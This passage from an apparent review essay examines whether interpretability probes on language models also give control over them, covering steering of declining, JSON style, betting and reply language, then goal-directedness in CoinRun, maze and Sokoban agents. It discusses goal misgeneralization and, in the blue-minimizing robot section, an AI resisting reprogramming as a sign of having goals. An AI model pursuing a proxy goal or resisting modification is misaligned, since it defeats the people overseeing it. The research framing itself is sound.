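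Steering with such signals mostly failed. When the researchers added the mean difference between questions about invented and real things, the model declined less often and made up more answers. Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature that responded to unfamiliar names didn't change how often the model declined, and neither did switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished the two sets of questions. Steering with a second detection direction, built from the output weights of cautious first words such as "Unfortunately", reduced made-up answers from about 70 percent to 40 percent.

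The mean difference was the better steering direction in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, but it backfired in those of Galeone and colleagues. The results are compatible because the two groups averaged different things. Sadeghi and Becker compared true answers with false ones, so the difference was close to the behaviour they wanted to change. Galeone and colleagues compared two sets of questions, and the difference between a question about Norlandia and one about France need not resemble the difference between declining and answering.

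Gemma's JSON formatting, by contrast, was easy to steer. When asked for data in JSON format, Gemma surrounds it with marks that set off a block of code. A single direction, the output weights for an opening bracket minus those for the code mark, both distinguished answers with the marks from answers without them and switched between the two. Adding enough of this direction removed the marks every time and left the answers correct, whereas none of 100 random directions had any effect.

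### Why the angle doesn't predict control

Galeone and colleagues measured the angle between their second detection direction and a direction for declining to answer. The cosine was 0.12, or about 83 degrees, and in three other models it was between 0.13 and 0.20. They tested and rejected the idea that a behaviour is easier to steer when the angle is smaller.

One problem is that a concept can have many good detectors. The two detection directions for invented names both separated the questions almost perfectly but were about 83 degrees apart, so there was no single detection direction from which to measure the angle. Another problem is that the easy behaviour also had a large angle when the researchers measured it the same way. A direction built from the activations for the two JSON styles was nearly perpendicular to the one that controlled them. The angle had seemed to be zero only because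 the researchers had used one direction for both detection and control. Finally, models with similar angles behaved very differently. Gemma made up most of its answers, while a small Llama model declined to answer every question about an invented thing.

Galeone and colleagues still regard the small positive cosine as a robust sign of the gap between detection and control, because it was similar in all four models. A simpler explanation may be that they built the two directions from overlapping lists of words. "I" is on the favoured side of both and "The" is on the opposed side of both, while "It" is favoured in one and opposed in the other. If every word had its own perpendicular direction of equal length, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Real words are not perpendicular, so the agreement with the measured 0.12 could be a coincidence, but we shouldn't treat a cosine this small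 as a fact about how the models work until someone repeats the measurement with lists that don't overlap.

The two behaviours differed in how well the steering direction also worked as a detector. It worked almost perfectly for the JSON style, but for invented names it ranked the questions correctly only about 70 percent of the time. This is a more useful test than the angle, although two behaviours are too few to establish a rule.

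The researchers also tried tilting the detection direction 15 degrees toward the one for declining. With the tilted direction, the model declined 73 percent of new questions about obviously invented names, up from 40, and 60 percent of those about subtler inventions, up from 13. It wrongly declined only one of 55 real questions. It isn't clear that the tilt helped, because the researchers didn't test the untilted direction on these questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the model declined 90 percent of the time with the tilted direction and 85 percent with the untilted one, a difference of one question.

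### A signal about gains and losses that didn't affect bets

Gamblers who are behind tend to take more risk while they are still playing, to win their money back, and less once they have settled the loss. Economists call an unsettled loss a paper loss and a settled one a realised loss. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked 25 language models to choose bets after both kinds of outcome. Wording affected the choices, but the models did not follow the human pattern. After realised losses, for example, larger losses led to larger bets.

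They then examined the four-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. Using 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was paper or realised, they computed the mean difference in activations at layer 18. On new pairs, the realised prompt scored higher 91 percent of the time. This fell to 81 percent on pairs that also asked for a bet, still far above chance.

If the model used this signal to choose its bets, pushing the signal one way should raise them and pushing it the other way should lower them. The median change was zero at every strength, in both directions. On a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, the average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs with pushes toward "realised" and by 12 francs with a push toward "paper". Since opposite pushes had the same small effect, the model was probably reacting to the disturbance itself rather than to the meaning of the push. The signal's natural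 variation had no visible effect either, as larger differences in score within pairs did not go with larger differences in the bet.

A failed steering attempt is hard to interpret unless the researchers can show that the steering changed something. Walsh and Barkett therefore asked the model directly whether each outcome was paper or realised. Strong steering toward "realised" raised the share of "realised" answers from 14 to 20 percent, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 12. The effects were small, and an error had duplicated the instructions in some prompts. Even without steering, only 52 percent of the model's answers were right. The probe therefore distinguished paper from realised outcomes much more accurately from the activations than the model did in its answers.

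This makes the result harder to explain by poor steering alone, since the model seems to make little use of the signal even when the question is about what the signal distinguishes. Walsh and Barkett warn that they tested one model and steered it at only one layer and only at the last token. Steering at several layers or earlier in the prompt might still have worked.

*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) addressed some of these doubts in a study of empathy. It found directions that cleanly separated emotional from other text in three models. The study pushed on all layers at once and tried a direction based on what the models produce as well as one based on what they read, but automated empathy scores changed partially at best. It also checked that the method could produce an effect, and counted a failure as meaningful only where that check had succeeded.

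### A direction that both detects and controls

Probes sometimes find something a model uses. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) studied what determines the language of a model's reply, using two models with one or two billion weights. At each layer he looked for the main patterns of variation in the activations and picked the one that best separated two languages, such as English and Chinese, so the chosen pattern is a detector by construction.

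The direction was also effective at controlling the language of the replies. At layer 18 of a Qwen model, a strong push toward Chinese made 99 percent of the characters in replies to English prompts Chinese. With random pushes of the same size, 3 percent were Chinese. Steering also worked between English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, so the direction doesn't just switch between scripts. Milder pushes were often enough, and the replies usually remained fluent.

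When Srivastav then removed the signal from the last layer instead of adding to it, the share of Chinese characters in replies to Chinese prompts fell from 89 to 18 percent, and the model mostly went back to English. Removing it from the early or middle layers changed nothing, although pushing Chinese replies toward English worked well in the middle layers. A push at one layer can therefore change the reply even when the reply doesn't depend on the signal there. Later layers may restore the missing information from other activations.

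Language is perhaps an unusually favourable case. It affects nearly every word of a reply, so what the model must produce is very close to what the researcher measures. The JSON style is similar. But whether a country exists, or whether someone has settled a loss, could affect a reply in many ways or not at all. The pattern fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it on a wide range of concepts chosen in advance.

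### Unused signals and artificial pushes

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange, Richmond and colleagues, 2026) organises a survey of the word "representation" in several fields around two ideas: information that a system could use, and information that it does use. A probe provides evidence only of the first. It is useful for a language model to keep many facts about a text in its activations, because any of them might help to predict a later word. A probe can draw on thousands of neurons, so it can recover many distinctions that have no effect on the current reply. Those distinctions may affect a different reply, so "unused" should always refer to a particular task.

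Successful steering shows only that the model can respond to a signal, which may never occur in normal operation. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school" again and again, but this is little evidence of how it handles ordinary sentences. Researchers who stimulated command neurons faced the same objection when they made the cells fire faster than they ever did naturally.

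Some behaviours also change under almost any push. Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward "I don't know" on questions they had answered wrongly. This raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model had given varying wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had kept giving the same wrong answer. Random pushes had a smaller effect on the first group of questions, of 1 to 9 points, but stronger random pushes also affected that group far more than the second. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come largely from how easily their answers change. Without the random pushes, it would have looked like evidence that the direction represents the model's own uncertainty.

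The size of the push also matters. Zhao and colleagues added one mean difference, which moves an average harmless request to where an average harmful one is. When Srivastav compared his direction with random ones at layer 18, he pushed by five times the average distance between the two languages, well beyond a natural difference. Walsh and Barkett's strongest push, 150 units, was about as large as the average gap of 137 between their two kinds of betting prompt, assuming they measured both on the same scale. Its failure to change the bets is therefore more informative than the failure of a much weaker push would have been.

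Researchers can avoid some of these problems with activation patching, if they insert activations from another real input. Galeone and colleagues ran Gemma once so that it produced plain JSON and once so that it added the code marks. When they copied the activations of six late layers from the first run into the second, the marks disappeared in all ten trials. But they copied everything in those layers, so they couldn't tell which part removed the marks. A narrower version would copy only the component along one direction, for instance from a harmful request to a harmless one. If the reply changed, the researchers would know that differences of a natural size along that direction are enough to change it.

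## Learned networks: when a response counts as pursuing a goal

Adding a refusal direction to a language model's activations makes it refuse, but doesn't show that it refuses in order to achieve anything. Philosophers usually separate responses, which associations can explain, from purposive actions, which need to be explained by reasons. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, bases the distinction on the fact that purposive actions normally happen only when they fulfil the agent's purpose. We can therefore examine an automatic response by making it pointless and seeing whether it still occurs, much as experimenters did when they kept moving the digger wasp's cricket.

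### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's 2011 blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes an imaginary robot that fails this test. The robot rolls forward, sweeps its camera around and measures how much blue is in the picture. If the amount passes a threshold, it stops, fires a laser at the blue area and moves on. Anyone watching would probably conclude that its goal is to get rid of blue things, perhaps as a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells marked with blue dye.

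Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would remove the blue, but every time the robot enters the room, it fires at the hologram, which has no effect. If someone covers the robot's camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots at yellow things. Alexander calls the robot a "behavior-executor" because it only carries out its program; the goal of removing blue belonged to the people who built it.

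Daniel Dennett's view makes the answer depend more on the surroundings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Where there are no holograms or trick lenses, "it destroys blue things" predicts every shot, but in the hologram room it wrongly predicts an attack on the projector. Narrowing the goal to "shoot at whatever looks blue" gives the right prediction in every case, but Alexander compares such repairs to overfitting a curve. He has a point, because the narrowed goal just restates the program. Dennett's criterion is more helpful when one goal predicts many different actions that nobody could easily work out from the program. For example, Alexander predicts the computer's moves in the strategy game *Civilization IV* by assuming that it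 wants to win.

One reader objected in the comments that something can fail at a goal and still have it. A thermostat near a strong enough heater can't keep the room cool, but it is still a thermostat. Alexander answered by asking what the robot would do if someone tried to change its program. A robot with the goal of killing terrorists would resist a hacker who wanted it to build cars, because the change would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-minimizing robot does nothing to stop anyone from fitting the lens.

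If a system resisted a hacker's attempt to change its program, that would be good evidence that it has a goal. Failing to resist is only weak evidence that it lacks one, because to resist, the system has to know that it has a program, that someone is about to change it, and how it would behave afterwards. A hungry rat can be looking for food without knowing anything comparable about its own brain.

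Kenton and colleagues (2023) proposed a less demanding test, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts. They define an agent as a system that would change how it acts if it knew that its actions affected the world differently. A rat will usually stop pressing a lever once it learns that the lever no longer delivers food. The robot would keep shooting even if its laser turned things blue, because nothing in its program depends on what a shot does.

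Another commenter, Wei Dai, imagined a second robot that behaves the same way for a different reason. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers grids with less blue. This robot would also shoot at the hologram, but only because it wrongly predicts that the shot will change the hologram's colour. An observer would have to correct that prediction or look inside the robots to tell them apart.

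### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave early examples of a similar problem in trained networks. They used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and nothing else earned a reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the character usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

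Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained for. Alternatively, the network may never have had a goal and may have learned only to keep moving right and jump over whatever was in the way.

The share of coins an agent collects is weak evidence that it is pursuing them, because coins often lie on the route. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The standard agent could have done slightly better just because it was better at staying alive.

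The character's original behaviour fitted two goals, moving right and reaching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues used a better test to distinguish them, letting the character pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, which rules out the wall as its destination.

The network also contained a critic, whose estimates of future reward help train the actor, the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was touching the wall but had not yet passed through it. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and anyone who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong moves.

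The experiment gives only weak support for calling "move right" a goal, because it is so close to a simple command. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal criterion, which compares how probable a path is if the system is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the system is following a fixed rule. In a small grid, they calculated the probability of reward pursuit as 0.9999 for a program that reliably went to where its target used to be, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when it started from an unfamiliar square. But they note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and they did not apply it to CoinRun.

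Another of their games is a closer parallel to the hologram. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys displayed in a corner of the screen. An agent whose goal was to have keys would have no reason to do this, because it already had them, so the behaviour makes more sense as a response to things that look like keys.

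More varied training largely removes the CoinRun problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when they placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. These results show that the original training didn't distinguish the coin from its usual place. They don't show whether the retrained agent has the goal of getting coins or just moves toward anything that looks like one.

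### Editing a network's signal for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside another of Langosco's agents, a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five-square region at the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

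The researchers first tried to predict this choice in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated. Their predictions, based on three distances, were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps. An agent that weighed the effort of getting to the cheese should respond only to the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. So the cheese seems to attract this agent partly by being close to it in the picture, which makes the cheese more like a trigger than a goal.

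About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that roughly correspond to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, Mini and colleagues found high activations at the cheese's position. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a second maze and checked the network's most likely move at the fork. The move changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place, so the channels probably also carry a little information about things besides the cheese's position.

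Raising a single activation out of 32,768 could also redirect the network, which often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. But the edit didn't work for every location, and moving the cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels. The network must therefore also track the cheese in other ways.

Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the evidence fits a cheese detector at least as well. Electrically stimulating a toad's tectum can make the toad snap at empty space, and we can describe this as a false perception of prey without mentioning the toad's goals. Likewise, the edited network may be detecting cheese where there is none. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations often has the same effect as removing the cheese from the network's input.

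The network sometimes didn't go to the edited location, just as it sometimes doesn't go to real cheese. The channels therefore seem to mark a possible destination, while something else determines whether the network goes there. Finding what determines this would be better evidence of a goal. The researchers found a direction that made the network more likely to go to the corner when they added it, but subtracting it didn't make the network less likely to go there. The network's usual tendency to go to the corner therefore can't depend on that direction alone.

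### Finding and changing plans in Sokoban

We would expect an agent with a goal to find another way to reach it when the usual one is unavailable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this flexibility in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

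Some game-playing programs use a separate model of the game to try out moves before making them. This network had no such model, and Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway. They required a planner to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it does.

The network's activations form a grid that matches the puzzle's squares, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. The researchers trained linear probes to predict from these numbers whether and from which direction the player would next step onto each square, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the puzzle. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

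The paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. When the researchers made the player stand still for its first five steps, the network had 15 more rounds of computation, and the arrows better predicted what the player later did. At about the point in training when the probes began to work well, the network also began to solve more puzzles when given extra time.

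To test whether the arrows affected the player's moves, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which the network normally chose, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares along the short route and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the player solved the puzzle by the long route. They tested 200 puzzles with two routes for the player and 200 with two routes for a box, and repeated the tests with directions from untrained, random probes.

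| Layer edited | Player's route: trained probes | Player's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box's route in the third layer is probably the strongest evidence, because random edits there almost never worked. The results for the player's route look the most impressive, but the results of its random probes varied widely. The published spread implies that at least one of the five random probes succeeded in more than half of the puzzles at each layer, so it seems fairly easy to divert the player from its shortest path.

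The edits marked only the first step of the long route. The network had to work out the remaining moves, and it still got all the boxes onto their targets. It therefore reached the same end by different means, which the blue-minimizing robot can't do. The arrows for boxes would also come close to meeting Ward's requirement for a directive representation. To push a box right, the player has to get to its left side, and the moves this takes depend on where the player is standing.

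Writing "never" on the short route might instead work like putting up a wall, and the network would change its plan because it represents open squares as blocked. It would still have to plan around obstacles, but the edit would be closer to a false perception than to a changed intention.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it first marks an unworkable route for a box and then replaces it with a longer one that works. They present these as descriptive evidence, and a simpler process might produce the same pictures. If arrows spread from boxes and targets, and faded wherever they ran into a wall or failed to join up, routes that don't work would disappear without the network predicting where they lead. The experiment also doesn't show whether anything in the network represents the goal of having all the boxes on their targets,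 because the researchers read and edited only the routes.

### A score for goal-directedness

Dennett's criterion doesn't require looking inside a system, and MacDermott and colleagues made it quantitative. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. Since an agent can pursue a goal badly, the prediction can assume any level of skill.

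Suppose that a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. An observer who assumes that it wants the cheese predicts a move toward it with probability $p$. The score, using natural logarithms, is

$$G = \max_p\left[0.8\ln p + 0.2\ln(1-p)\right] - \ln\tfrac12$$

The best choice of $p$ is 0.8, which makes the first part −0.50. Since $\ln\tfrac12$ is −0.69, the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chooses at random gets zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give this last score a minus sign instead.

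If the goal is unknown, one can calculate the score for many possible goals and take the highest. In an experiment on a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, both versions of the score fell toward zero as the agent's actions became more random. Enlarging the target area lowered the score for reaching it, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target, and a narrower goal therefore predicted its moves better.

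The score does not distinguish random failures from systematic ones. Suppose the blue-minimizing robot chooses between a real blue object and a grey one in 80 percent of rooms, and between a hologram and its projector in the rest. It always shoots at what looks blue, so it removes the blue 80 percent of the time. Its score for the goal of removing blue is 0.19, the same as the mouse's, although the mouse fails at random and the robot fails in every room with a hologram. With the same program, the robot would score the maximum of 0.69 if there were no holograms and zero if half the rooms had them.

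MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two nearly identical systems can get very different scores in different situations. The score also depends on the choice of goal. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, so a useful measure has to be based on effects outside the system. A low score may also just mean that nobody thought of the right goal.

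The score depends only on choices and their effects, so Alexander's robot and Wei Dai's robot would get the same score if they behaved alike. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding a network's algorithm might reveal which goals would survive a change of surroundings. In 2024 they thought this was still too ambitious and that studying behaviour was more practical. The Sokoban experiment shows that understanding the algorithm was already feasible for a small network whose possible plans were easy to guess.

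### Must an agent's goals fit together?

The philosopher Nicholas Shea notes in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025) that AI researchers often take agency to be simply the capacity to pursue and achieve goals. In *Representation and Agency*, his April 2026 summary of the paper, he distinguishes two ways of understanding this capacity. A system is outcome-directed if its behaviour shows the right pattern, whatever causes it. It is goal-directed if it has real internal representations of goals and uses them to choose what to do.

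Shea argues that an agent also needs some coherence, meaning its actions should not keep undermining each other. His example is a person at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of their friends. They have to weigh these goals fairly consistently. If their priority keeps switching, they may achieve neither goal, however well they plan each action.

Accounts based on behaviour already require coherence. Suppose a mouse has two conflicting goals, and goes toward the cheese half the time and away from it the other half, with no visible pattern. On MacDermott's measure, the mouse scores zero for the goal of getting cheese. An account based on internal representations could still call the mouse goal-directed, because a real representation of a goal might produce each move. Shea therefore thinks representational accounts should require coherence separately. He treats coherence as a matter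 of degree, since people are often incoherent too, and expects it to be needed more as systems choose in more complex ways.

Coherence can't be enough by itself, since the blue-minimizing robot has only one response and so can hardly work against itself. The requirement is more informative for the maze network, which has two possible destinations. Mini and colleagues could often predict which one it would head for at a fork, but a coherent agent would also have to keep heading there as it moved and the distances changed, or switch for a good reason. In Sokoban, pushing one box to its target can block another. Bush and colleagues saw the network change which target it was going to use for a box. Coherence requires this kind of adjustment, but a few examples can't show how reliably it happens.

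It is harder to say where a goal would be in a program built from a language model. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) starts from a definition by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, on which an agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. The paper locates a text generator's representational states in its weights and activations, and its motivating states in the user's prompt and any training after the model has learned to predict text. Part of the motivation would then change with every prompt while the rest stayed the same, so coherence would depend on how the model balances the two parts.

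This also affects how one could measure its goals. MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little, since that text is its own action. They add that the goal of an agent that follows instructions has to include the instruction. A researcher might therefore ask such an agent to fix a failing program, then record whether the program works. The researcher could also block the usual solution to test whether the agent looks for another, and change the instruction to test whether its efforts change too. Reading the agent's plans would be harder, because a plan for repairing a program has no obvious format, whereas Bush and colleagues could guess that a Sokoban plan would consist of directions on a grid.
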